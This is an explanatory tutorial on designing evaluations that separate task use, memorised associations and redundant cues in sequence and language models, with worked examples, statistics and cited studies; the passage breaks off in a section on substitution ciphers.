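# How to tell whether a sequence model uses the task it is given, memorised associations or redundant cues

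## Three explanations for a correct answer

A sequence model predicts the next item in a series from the items before it. In a language model the items are word pieces; other sequence models predict labels or actions. The model's context is all the input it receives before it answers. The context normally ends with a query, the input that the model must answer. It often also includes task information, which specifies what to do with the query. This is either an instruction or a set of demonstrations, which are worked examples that pair an input with its output. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two demonstrations, "hello → bonjour" and "thank you → merci", followed by the query "goodbye" and a third arrow.

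Suppose the model continues with "au revoir". It could have reached this correct answer in three ways. It may have inferred from the demonstrations that the task was translation into French. It may have memorised the link between "goodbye" and "au revoir" during training, in which case it would give that answer under almost any instruction. Or arrows may have accompanied French translations so regularly in the training data that the arrow alone prompted a French translation. These processes would lead to different answers if the prompt asked for German. Ordinary accuracy, the share of right answers on a test that resembles the training data, often cannot distinguish them.

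### Learning in the weights and learning from the context

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns a context into a prediction. During training, a program feeds the model many sequences, compares each prediction with the item that came next, and adjusts the weights to make that item more probable. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and only the context changes between uses. Most current language models are transformers, networks that represent each item of the context as a list of numbers and revise these lists in successive layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes how much each position should draw from each earlier position and mixes in information accordingly.

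In-weights learning stores links between inputs and answers in the weights during training. In-context learning uses earlier items in the context to answer a query, without changing the weights. Many researchers use "in-context learning" only for learning from demonstrations. Lampinen and colleagues argue for a wider sense that covers any sequence task in which earlier items help predict later ones, including following instructions. The wider sense is more useful for testing, because a model can fail to use an instruction just as it can fail to use a demonstration.

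### Apples, lemons and borders

A hypothetical model learns to name the category, colour or shape of objects. Each training item consists of a task word, an object and a decorative border. The border is made of stars for every category item, waves for every colour item and dots for every shape item. Lemons appear with all three tasks, but apples appear only with the category task because of an accident of data collection.

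| Object | Task word | Border | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | category | stars | fruit |
| lemon | category | stars | fruit |
| lemon | colour | waves | yellow |
| lemon | shape | dots | oval |

The border is a redundant cue because it matches the task throughout the data but does not define it. Here x is the query (the object), t is the task information, z is the redundant cue and a is the answer. The three explanations of a correct answer are three predictors that differ in what a depends on.

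- **p(a | x, t)**, the probability of answer a given the query and the task information. This predictor names whichever property of the object the task word asks for.
- **p(a | x)**, the probability of a given the query alone. This is a memorised association: "apple" leads to "fruit" whatever the task word is.
- **p(a | x, z)**, the probability of a given the query and the cue. This predictor takes the property from the border and makes no use of the task word. Such a rule is a shortcut, since it fails when border and task come apart.

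All three predictors output "fruit" for every apple item in the training data. Their outputs differ only on combinations that never occurred there. For example, if an apple appears inside a border of stars and the task is to name its colour, the predictor that uses the task word outputs "red", while the other two still output "fruit".

The training data do not determine p(a | x, t) when x is "apple" and t is "colour", because that pair has probability zero. Each predictor therefore represents a rule that extends to new combinations in its own way. The answer "red" comes from combining a rule learned on other objects with general knowledge about apples.

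A real cue can be much harder to spot than a border. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes an experiment in which the planted signal was whether the final answer appeared at an odd or even position in the model's written working.

### Why more test data of the same kind cannot help

Take any set of items in which the query alone reveals the task, so that t = g(x) for some function g. Knowing the task then adds nothing to knowing the query:

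p(a | x, t) = p(a | x, g(x)) = p(a | x).

Now suppose that the cue also reveals the task, t = h(z), and that the cue has no influence on the right answer once object and task are given. Then

p(a | x, z) = p(a | x, h(z)) = p(a | x, t).

On the apple items, both conditions hold and the three predictors assign the same probability to every answer. Any score computed from those answers is therefore the same for all three, so collecting more items of the same kind would not help a tester tell them apart.

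With lemons, the object no longer reveals the task, so a predictor that sees only the object must split its probability between "fruit", "yellow" and "oval", and it scores lower. The border still reveals the task, so the cue-following predictor still scores perfectly. The border does not have to match the task every time to cause this problem. If one item in a hundred had the wrong border, a model that followed borders would still get about 99 per cent right, and ordinary mistakes would easily hide the shortfall. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires only some statistical dependence between task and cue when it defines the same contrast for robots that follow the camera view instead of the instruction.

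The case in which the query reveals the task has a longer history in meta-learning, the study of systems that learn how to learn new tasks from a few examples. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, pointed out that a model can reach a low training error without its task data whenever it can infer the task from the test input. They define complete memorisation as the case where the prediction given the input and the task data equals the prediction given the input alone. In one of their examples, a network must report how far an object in an image has turned from its standard pose. The task data are images of the same object with known angles. With few training objects, the network can store the standard pose of each one. It will then succeed even on new images of those objects, so an ordinary test on data held out from training does not detect the memorisation.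 The network fails on a new object because only the task data reveal that object's standard pose.

Yin and colleagues describe a remedy for classification: reshuffle the assignment of labels to classes for every task, so that no input reveals its own label. They note that this doesn't work where the assignment can't be random, as with prescriptions for a patient's symptoms. A related ambiguity arises when a model must resume one of several sequences that appeared earlier in its context, each under its own label. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) sets out two candidate mechanisms, one that looks up the label and one that ignores it and infers the sequence from the current observation.

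The general form of this difficulty is called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the term to a training procedure that could return many different predictors with equally good held-out performance. They found that models that differed only in the random seed used in training could behave quite differently on tests outside the training distribution. They distinguish this from cases where a cue carries information of its own, such as surgeons' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement that may rest on facts outside the image, so the predictor with the best score on such data has to use them. The border around an apple, by contrast, adds no information to the task word. A model can use or ignore the border without scoring worse, and which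 it does depends on which is easier to learn under the training procedure.

The harm comes later, when the cue changes and the model does the wrong task. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which it is not. In one run, a tag resembling a web-index marker preceded every factual question. They then gave the agent new school mathematics problems with and without the tag. It searched the web on 40.1 per cent of the problems with the tag and 0.9 per cent of those without. Its accuracy was 83.0 per cent with the tag and 84.4 per cent without, so checking only the final answers would have revealed little of this change in behaviour.

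### Recognising a task and learning one

A model that does use its task information can do so in two ways. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, define task recognition as the use of demonstrations to identify a task that the model already knows from training. Task learning is the acquisition of an input-output rule that training did not supply. Their formal criterion concerns the pairing of inputs with labels. Under pure recognition,

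p(a | x, {(x₁, a₁), …, (x_K, a_K)}) = p(a | x, {x₁, …, x_K}, {a₁, …, a_K}).

The prediction depends on which inputs and which labels occur among the K demonstrations, but not on how they are paired. Film reviews followed by the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to identify the task as judging sentiment, even if some of the labels are wrong. Task learning depends on the pairing as well. If demonstrations label lemons and pears "dax" and carrots and leeks "wug", a model can answer "dax" for an apple only by working out what the new words mean.

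Recognition is easy to confuse with a memorised association because both draw on knowledge in the weights. If the demonstrations change from categories to colours, a model that recognises the task applies a different rule to "apple", while a model that relies on a memorised association still answers "fruit". Terms also vary between papers. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) contrasts task learning with "task retrieval", while *AudioICL-Bench* (2026) keeps Pan and colleagues' terms and applies them to audio models.

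A training objective can favour task recognition. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that when a model is trained on a fixed number of tasks, the best solution for the training objective interprets every new context as one of those tasks. Such a model makes full use of its demonstrations but still gives a wrong answer on a new task. It is less certain how deep the distinction between task recognition and task learning goes. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning via Attention Head Analysis* (2025) traces them to separable components of the attention layers, but Pan and colleagues concede that a model may learn a "new" mapping by relating it to concepts from training, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition.

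### When a changed answer is weak evidence

If altering the context changes a model's answer, something in the context had an effect, but it may have little to do with the task. Suppose a tester replaces "category" with "colour" and, for consistency, also replaces the border of stars with one of waves. If the answer changes from "fruit" to "red", either the task word or the border could explain the change.

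Text that contains no information about the task can also change a model's answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens (word pieces) of invented words before questions from four benchmarks. The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shifted by at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark, but its accuracy on individual questions changed more. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy per question changed by an average of 4.9 points after a correction for sampling noise, rising on some questions and falling on others. For Mistral Large 3, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the GPQA questions fell by 53.2 points.

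Measurements inside the model need the same caution, because demonstrations make a prompt longer whatever they contain. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) replaced demonstrations with random text of equal length and compared how far each shifted the model's internal state. The shift from random text was 79 per cent as large as the shift from demonstrations in Llama 3.3 70B, and 14 per cent as large in Granite 8B. The study covers only twelve models, and random text differs from demonstrations in more than its meaning, but this control requires only one extra run per item.

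A model can also copy its answer from the demonstrations without doing the task. If a model is shown "lemon, yellow" and "coin, silver", then "apple", and answers "silver", it has copied a label. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) tests translation models for such copying. The test includes a paraphrase of the query among the demonstrations and shuffles the translations so that each is paired with the wrong sentence. A model that matches inputs should produce the translation now paired with the paraphrase, while a model that copies blindly may produce any of the others. Copying was more common in models whose training contexts had always contained the examples most similar to the query.

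A changed answer is good evidence that the model uses the task it is given if the new task requires that answer, the cue has stayed the same, and irrelevant changes of similar size do not produce the same answer.

### Mixtures

A model can use more than one predictor. In the fruit example, it could use the task word for lemons, where the object alone leaves the answer open, and a memorised association for apples, where the object alone determines the answer. It could also use several predictors for the same item and divide its probability between "red" and "fruit".

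Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found blends of this second sort in small transformers trained on mixtures of tasks. A weighted average of two ideal predictors closely matched the transformers' outputs, with a mean R² of 0.97 on linear regression tasks (1 would be a perfect fit). One predictor assumes that the current task is among those seen in training, and the other allows for any task from the wider family. Wurgaft and colleagues call the first "memorizing", but in the regression setting it uses the context to choose among the remembered tasks, so it corresponds to task recognition and not to p(a | x).

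In large language models, the balance between memory and context also depends on the item and the wording. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. In 17 of the models, memorised answers were clearly more common for countries that texts mention frequently. Rephrasing the question could change a single model's share of memorised answers by tens of percentage points. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the choice between memory and context is "not a stable, model-level property".

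An average over many items does not show whether a model's behaviour varies within each item or only between items. A model that answers with the requested colour in 60 per cent of trials may follow the task word 60 per cent of the time for every object, or it may always follow it for six objects in ten and never for the rest. Sampling several separate answers to each item distinguishes the two cases.

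## Planning a test in which the explanations disagree

To separate task use, memory and cue-following, a tester lists the rival explanations and works out what each predicts in each possible condition. The tester then chooses conditions where the predictions differ and decides how to score the results before running the model.

### Predictions in seven conditions

In the apple example, the main competing explanations are that the model relies on the task word, that it relies on the object alone, and that it relies on the border. The tester should also list simpler possibilities, such as guessing or copying a word from the prompt, because they affect which items to use. An orange is a poor object for the colour task, since a model that repeats the object's name gives the right answer.

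Every row of the table below is about an apple, which appeared in training only with the category task. A dash means the explanation predicts no particular answer.

| Condition | Task word | Border | Task use | Memory | Cue use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | category | stars | fruit | fruit | fruit |
| Query only | none | none | – | fruit | – |
| Cue only | none | waves | – | fruit | red |
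| Task swapped | colour | stars | red | fruit | fruit |
| Cue swapped | category | waves | fruit | fruit | red |
| Unrelated context | unrelated words | none | – | fruit | – |
| Fully crossed | colour | dots | red | fruit | round |

All three explanations predict the same answer in the matched condition, so it cannot distinguish between them. But a model that fails it cannot do the basic task, and its other results then mean little. Swapping the task word distinguishes task use from the other two explanations, although the answer "fruit" could still come from memory or from the stars. Swapping the border shows whether the model relies on that cue, but does not distinguish task use from memory.

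The last row is the only one where each explanation predicts a different answer. It is a crossed item, which pairs one task with the cue or habitual input of another. The instruction asks for colour, the border is the cue for shape, and the apple usually appeared with the category task. The same design works for demonstrations that fit two rules, and for robots whose camera view suggests a different job from the one in the instruction.

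The query-only and unrelated-context rows have identical predictions, so any difference between their results measures the effect of adding any text. Unrelated text can resemble the relevant text more or less closely. *Context or Knowledge* (2026), which examines whether models can report where their answers came from, pairs each question with seven documents. One contains the true fact, two contain a false fact, two contain a fact about another subject, and two contain no facts. For a question about the capital of France, a sentence about the capital of Canada controls for the presence of a plausible-looking statement, while a text without facts controls only for the presence of words.

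### Checks before the crossed items

Answering "fruit" on a crossed item is evidence of memory only if the model also answers "fruit" when the prompt specifies no task. The query-only condition measures this prior answer. If the model answers "red" to "apple" alone, then "red" on the crossed item could come from memory or from the task word, and the tester should drop the item or change its task.

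*From Architecture to Output* (2026) follows this order with factual questions. Models answer a question about the capital of Australia, first with no context and then after a text that names Sydney. In the pilot, several models followed the planted statement on all 72 items, so the results could not show differences between them. The main experiment therefore used harder facts and longer texts.

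A model's prior answer may be stable yet have little to do with the object. If a model answers "fruit" for hammers and invented objects as well as apples, its answer reflects a preference for the word rather than a memory of apples. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) includes two useful checks of this kind. The first is a baseline that ignores the question and picks whichever option was most often correct in training. The second pairs each question with the answer options from a different question, so a model that uses the question should score at chance.

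The model must also be able to read each cue. A popular test of image classifiers combines the shape of one object with the surface texture of another and records which object the classifier names. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that one cue often obscured the other, as when an elephant's texture made a keyboard's outline unrecognisable. Human viewers agreed well about the shapes (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly about the textures (0.29), so a low score for texture could mean that nobody could see it. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the "texture" in these images also carried colour and parts of the outline, so a "texture" answer did not show reliance on texture alone.

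In the apple example, the cue-only condition shows whether a border can influence the model at all. A colour question with no border shows whether the model associates apples with red. If the model fails either check, its behaviour under conflict is hard to interpret.

### Fixing the scoring

The tester decides before the run which words belong to each class of answer. "Crimson" presumably counts as "red", but "a red fruit" fits two explanations, and a refusal fits none. If the tester decides such cases after the run, or chooses among prompts after seeing their scores, the tester's hopes can influence the result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a re-analysis of hypotheses that researchers had tested with labels from language models. Changing the model or prompt led to incorrect conclusions for 31 per cent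 of the hypotheses. Someone who deliberately chose the settings could reverse the direction of 68 per cent of the significant effects.

If another language model sorts the answers, people should label a sample of them too. Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that significance tests on a judge model's raw scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with people. The remedy is to estimate the judge's bias from the human labels and correct for it.

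The scoring also needs a class for answers that no explanation predicts. Kim and colleagues report that when standard image networks could choose any label, they named the shape in 4 per cent of images whose shape and texture conflicted, and the texture in 21 per cent. When only a preselected set of labels counted, the figures rose to 20 and 30 per cent, so much of the apparent use of shape came from discarding first choices outside that set.

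The tester should report the share of answers in each class, not just the ratio between two classes. Kim and colleagues point out that a model with 8 per cent shape answers and 2 per cent texture answers has the same ratio as one with 80 and 20 per cent.

### Why two answer options are too few

Suppose a test offers only "red" and "fruit", and the model answers "red" to 60 per cent of the colour questions. It is tempting to conclude that it used the task word 60 per cent of the time. Psychologists have a standard formula for such cases, which Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch (2024), in *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models*, illustrate with a memory test. If D is the probability that the relevant process succeeds and g is the probability of guessing the right answer when it fails, then

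p(correct) = D + (1 − D)g.

With D = 0.2 and g = 0.5, this gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A model that used the task on 20 per cent of the items and tossed a coin on the other 80 per cent would score 60 per cent. So would a model that used the task on 60 per cent of the items and answered "fruit" from memory on the rest. One observed share therefore cannot determine both D and g. In general, each condition provides one fewer independent share than it has answer classes, and the number of unknowns must not exceed the total number of these shares over all conditions.

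Adding a condition can distinguish the two explanations. If the tester asks the same model for the category, a guesser will answer "fruit" 60 per cent of the time, while a model that falls back on memory will answer "fruit" every time, because the task and the memorised association now give the same answer. This assumes that the model uses the task equally often for both task words.

Experiments on human memory use the same logic. In *The representational nature of action–effect relations*, participants learn which key press produces an effect. Later, they must press the same key in one condition and the other key in a second condition. Explicit memory lets them follow either instruction, while implicit memory makes them repeat the original key press in both conditions.

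Adding an answer option that none of the explanations predicts also helps, because it lets us estimate how often the model guesses. For example, "metal" could be added to "red", "round" and "fruit". If guesses are spread evenly across the four options, a quarter of them should be "metal", so the share of guesses is about four times the share of "metal" answers.

For a test with K options, chance is 1/K, or the average of 1/K if the number of options varies. *MuseBench* (2026) corrects each score with the formula

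(accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

Corrected for chance, an accuracy of 60 per cent becomes 0.20 with two options, which is the value of D above, and 0.47 with four. But accuracy above 1/K need not reflect the ability being tested. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* reports 34.0 per cent accuracy on medical questions, where chance was 25.0 per cent, from simply picking the option whose internal representation in an existing language model was closest to the question's. Free answers have no simple chance level, so the better baseline is how often the model outputs "red" in the query-only and unrelated-context conditions.

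The test can also let the model abstain. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tests a scheme that subtracts 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong answer among n options, so that random guessing scores zero on average. However, strong GPT models rarely abstained under this scheme, so a lack of abstentions does not rule out guessing.

### Counting 200 answers

Suppose that the tester builds 200 crossed items from 200 different objects and asks each question once. The model's answers fall into four classes.

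| Answer class | For the apple | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | red | 124 | 62% | 55.1–68.4% |
| Cue | round | 46 | 23% | 17.7–29.3% |
| Memory | fruit | 20 | 10% | 6.6–14.9% |
| Other | anything else | 10 | 5% | 2.7–9.0% |

The interval expresses how much a share could vary by luck if the tester had drawn a different 200 objects of the same kind. In the textbook version, the standard error of a share p from n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For the task answers,

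√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) = 0.034, and 1.96 × 0.034 = 0.067,

so the share is 62 per cent, plus or minus about 7 percentage points. Halving that margin would take 800 items.

The table uses the Wilson interval, which is more reliable than the textbook interval for small samples and for shares near 0 or 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it, or a Bayesian equivalent, for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The choice makes little difference for the 62 per cent here. It matters more in an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), which has a share of 0.88 and only 30 observations. The textbook interval there runs from 0.76 to almost 1, and the Wilson interval from 0.72 to 0.96.

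If the model had chosen from four options, including one unrelated word, the ten "other" answers would suggest about 40 guesses in all, ten in each class. Subtracting these leaves 114 answers for task use, 36 for the cue and 10 for memory, which halves the evidence for memory. The correction assumes that the guesses were spread evenly, and we can't test this with the four counts because the correction already uses all of them.

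### Blends within items and differences between them

The 62 per cent share of task answers could come from a blend within every item or from differences between items. Asking each item twice is enough to separate these cases. In a uniform blend, both answers follow the task on 0.62², or 38 per cent, of the items. If every item is consistent, they do so on 62 per cent. For cases in between, let θ be an item's own probability of a task answer. The share of items with two task answers is then the average of θ², and

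average of θ² − (average of θ)² = variance of θ between items.

A variance of zero means that the model treats all items alike.

To find out why an item behaves as it does, the tester runs every object through all the conditions and reads each object's answers together, because repetition alone does not explain the behaviour. Answering "fruit" for an object in every condition fits memory, while an answer that changes with the border but not with the task word fits cue use. Averaging the answers within each condition hides these patterns. Erdfelder and colleagues raise the same problem for human data, where a model can fit the pooled answers well but fit no single participant.

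Repeating a question is useful only if the model's answers can vary. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most probable one, so a model that gives "red" a 62 per cent probability would answer "red" every time and appear to rely only on the task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. If the answer is a single word, the tester can detect a blend without repeating the question by reading the probabilities of "red", "round" and "fruit" directly from the model's output.

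Where repetition is necessary, a few repeats give most of the benefit. In an example of Miller's with questions of evenly spread difficulty, sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. More repeats cannot reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

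Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, estimate the distribution of θ over all items at once, which makes better use of a few repeats per item. From five attempts per question on 3,600 science questions, they predicted measures of success over 60 attempts with an average error of 1.4 percentage points. Calculating these measures directly from each question's own success rate gave an error of 13.7 points. If answers were scored on whether they follow the task instead of whether they are correct, the same method would estimate how much items differ in how often the model follows the task. The method assumes that repeated answers to an item are independent.

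### Comparing conditions on the same items

A tester often wants to know whether changing a condition altered the answers. Suppose the 200 colour questions produce 144 task answers with no border and 124 with the conflicting border. Both conditions use the same objects, and some objects are easier than others in both, so comparing each object's answers across the two conditions removes that shared variation. Treating the results as two unrelated samples does not remove it, and gives a difference of 10 percentage points with an interval from about 1 to 19.

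Say that 114 objects produce a task answer in both conditions, 30 only without the border and 10 only with it. McNemar's test uses just the objects whose result changed. With b and c as the two counts of changes, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the statistic as

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|30 − 10| − 1)² / 40 = 9.0.

Values above 3.84 occur less than 5 per cent of the time if the border has no effect, so this is fairly strong evidence that the border interferes. The paired interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 16 points. The statistical library *evalci* (2026) switches to an exact version of the test when fewer than 25 items change.

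Seven conditions allow 21 pairwise comparisons, and one in twenty would look significant by chance. The tester should therefore name the important ones in advance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single overall test for several models that answer the same questions. The same test can be used to compare conditions instead of models.

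### Items, prompts and training runs

These calculations assume independent items. If the tester had made the 200 items from 50 objects in four wordings each, and the four wordings always gave the same result, the sample would in effect contain 50 items. The margin around 62 per cent would then grow from 7 to 13 points. Miller found a larger effect on DROP, a test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Repeated answers to the same question are also grouped, so ten answers to each of 20 items do not amount to 200 independent items.

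A prompt template is also a sample of one. Fouilhé and colleagues' finding that rephrasing can shift a model's share of memorised answers by tens of points shows the danger. Messing expresses the uncertainty of an average score as a sum of terms, of which the main ones here are

variance = (variance between items)/N + (variance between prompts)/V,

where N is the number of items and V the number of prompts. More items do nothing to reduce the second term. If wording shifts the share of task answers by a standard deviation of 5 points, 200 items under one prompt have a margin of about 12 points instead of 7. Spreading the same 200 items over ten prompts brings it back to roughly 7. Wording does not always matter so much. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy under four prompts ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent. A small pilot with several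 prompts shows which situation applies.

Testing a claim about a training method or type of network requires more than one training run, though a claim about one finished model can be tested on that model alone. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, with 80 runs per setting that differed only in their random seed. The training questions fitted both a rule based on grammatical structure and one based on word order. On test sentences where the rules gave different answers, a network following the structural rule would score 100 per cent and one following the word-order rule would score 0. Networks with three layers scored around 70 per cent, so single runs applied the rules inconsistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100 per cent and some scored 0. Averaging runs like these could also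 give 70 per cent, even though none of them scored near that.

Runs can also differ in when they settle on one rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that some runs kept switching between the two rules during training while their accuracy on ordinary test items stayed stable.

Larger models vary too. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in benchmark accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on the same data in the same order, with only their starting weights differing. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of one training recipe for a 35-billion-parameter model differed by up to 7.7 percentage points in accuracy, more than any change to the data or recipe produced. That comparison took one extra training run and overturned five conclusions the researchers had already written down.

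### The probes in *Encode Once, Answer Many*

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied much of this design to CLIK, a network that converts a document into a small set of extra weights for a language model. The language model then answers questions about the document without having it in its input. Ordinary test scores could not show whether the answers came from the document. On the reading test ROPES, CLIK scored 49.4 on a 100-point measure of word overlap with the right answer, but the language model alone scored 35.6 with no access to the document.

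The researchers therefore built probes that only the document could answer, and others that set it against memory:

- **Paired documents.** Two copies of a passage differ in one fact, which each copy replaces with its own made-up name or date. The question is the same for both.
- **Invented facts.** The passage describes fictional people, places or things that no training text could have mentioned.
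- **Contradicted facts.** The passage contradicts something well known, such as the location of a famous landmark.
- **Swapped contexts.** The system receives an unrelated passage that does not contain the answer.

They compared CLIK with two earlier systems of the same type, Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, and with the language model both on its own and given the document as text. The table gives percentages of answers. The "neither" column is the remainder after subtracting the answers that followed the document or memory.

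| System | Paired: own copy right | Paired: both right | Invented facts right | Contradicted: follows document | Contradicted: follows memory | Contradicted: neither | Swapped context: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 18.4 |
| Document as text | 93.8 | 88.6 | 91.4 | 84.7 | 11.9 | 3.4 | 17.1 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 43.2 | 22.8 | 44.9 | 37.9 | 55.4 | 6.7 | 16.5 |
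| SHINE | 53.2 | 34.9 | 54.6 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 18.0 | 17.4 |
| CLIK | 72.5 | 56.3 | 67.4 | 56.1 | 32.4 | 11.5 | 17.5 |

The row without a document serves as the query-only condition. It shows that the model cannot guess the made-up values and already knew every contradicted fact. The swapped contexts serve as the unrelated-context condition. Scores there stay close to the 18.4 per cent of the model alone, so adding weights does not in itself improve the answers. Compared with these baselines, CLIK's 72.5 per cent on the paired documents is good evidence that its answers depend on the particular document, although less reliably than when the model reads the text.

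The older systems, SHINE and Doc-to-LoRA, follow the document almost equally often, in 39.0 and 37.9 per cent of answers. SHINE gives fewer answers from memory, mainly because more of its answers match neither source. Leaving out the "neither" column therefore makes SHINE appear to favour the document more, at 48 per cent against 41 for Doc-to-LoRA.

Whether CLIK captured a fact seems to have depended heavily on the made-up value itself. If its success depended only on the passage and question, it would get both copies in a pair right or both wrong, and "both right" would equal 72.5 per cent. If its success on one copy were independent of its success on the other, the figure would be 0.725², or 52.6 per cent. The observed 56.3 per cent is much closer to the second value, and random sampling cannot explain this because the model always chose its most probable word.

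None of the probes varies a redundant cue. A made-up name may stand out from the ordinary text around it, so a system could do well on the paired documents by storing only the strangest name in each passage. Changing several facts in the same passage and asking about each would test for this.

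## Using material the model cannot have memorised

If no memorised association can supply an answer, a correct answer must come from the context. Suppose a tester invents a fruit, the dorrin, and describes it as purple, bitter and long. No training text mentions dorrins, so a model that names the colour correctly has almost certainly used the description.

The argument is strongest when chance decides the answer after training has ended. If the tester draws the dorrin's colour at random from K colours, the weights hold no information about the draw. For any guess a that a model makes without the description,

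p(a is right | x, weights) = 1/K.

If colours are assigned at random from a set of ten, a model that ignores the context will average 10 per cent whatever it has memorised, and a reliably higher score requires using the context. Fiction made up by a person gives weaker protection against memorised associations. An author who invents a sour yellow fruit is probably thinking of a lemon, and a model could make the same guess.

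New material rules out memory but not redundant cues. If every colour question has a border of waves, a model can pick the right part of the description by using the border instead of the task word, so the tester still has to vary the cues. New material is never new in every respect, as the table shows.

| Material | What is new | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of words | the sequence | the words, and perhaps the rule |
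| Ciphered text | the meaning of some words | the other words, the answers and the underlying task |
| Altered answers | the words that serve as answers | the inputs and the underlying task |
| Invented documents | facts, rules and procedures | the language, the type of document and general reasoning |

Researchers who train a small model themselves can keep whole classes of object out of its training data. Someone testing a language model that is already trained has to choose which parts of the test material to make new.

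### Random words

Ten words drawn at random from a list of 1,000 can form 10³⁰ different sequences. A training corpus of a trillion words contains at most 10¹² ten-word sequences, so the chance that it includes a randomly drawn one is below one in 10¹⁸.

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) built four tasks from such sequences and ran them on several Llama models and on Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. In the copying task, a random pattern and a target word appear, followed by unrelated words and then the pattern again, and the model must produce the target. A harder version inserts different random words into each copy of the pattern. In the position task, each demonstration pairs a list of words with the word at one fixed position. If the rule is to repeat the second word, "total mark Yolk" is paired with "mark". In the labelling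 task, certain words in a list determine its label.

Each score below is the percentage of 1,000 items on which the target was the model's most probable next word piece.

| Task | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, ten-word pattern | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Copying, ten random words inserted | 45.2 | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Position: first of four | 61.9 | 77.8 | 87.8 |
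| Position: second of four | 12.8 | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Position: third of four | 23.3 | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| Position: fourth of four | 62.6 | 90.1 | 99.1 |
| Labelling, no distracting words | 97.5 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Labelling, ten distracting words | 65.7 | 66.9 | 71.8 |

The copying scores rule out recall of the sequences themselves. They are weaker evidence that a model can learn a new rule, because ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, and training on it rewards copying. The position task is better evidence of this, since only the demonstrations show which position to copy from. Picking one of the four words at random would score 25 per cent. Pythia 12B did little better than that when the rule was to repeat the second or third word, but it usually succeeded with the first or last.

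Even with random sequences, training affects the score through the individual word pieces. Niu and colleagues repeated the copying task with pieces from different parts of the model's vocabulary. The procedure that builds the vocabulary adds common pieces first, so later pieces tend to be rarer. Accuracy fell as the pieces became rarer, with a correlation of −0.76 for Pythia 12B. During training, that model learned to copy common pieces first, and the difference between common and rare pieces later shrank but did not disappear.

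A model may do worse on a made-up word such as "dorrin" than on "apple" because the pieces of the new name were rare in its training data, even if it reads both descriptions equally well. The tester should therefore compare new material with familiar material whose words are about equally common.

### Substitution ciphers

A substitution cipher keeps a real task but changes the meaning of some words. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) apply one to the inputs of demonstrations and queries. In one version, each word on the cipher's list has its own fixed substitute, so every "love" might become "today". A model could in principle work out the mapping from the demonstrations and then do the original task.

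Let V be the model's vocabulary and S the set of word pieces that the cipher changes, a share r of V. The fixed cipher c maps the pieces one to one, so it has an inverse c⁻¹. If h is the original rule, with h(x) = a, then the right answer to a ciphered query x′ is

a = h(c⁻¹(x′)).

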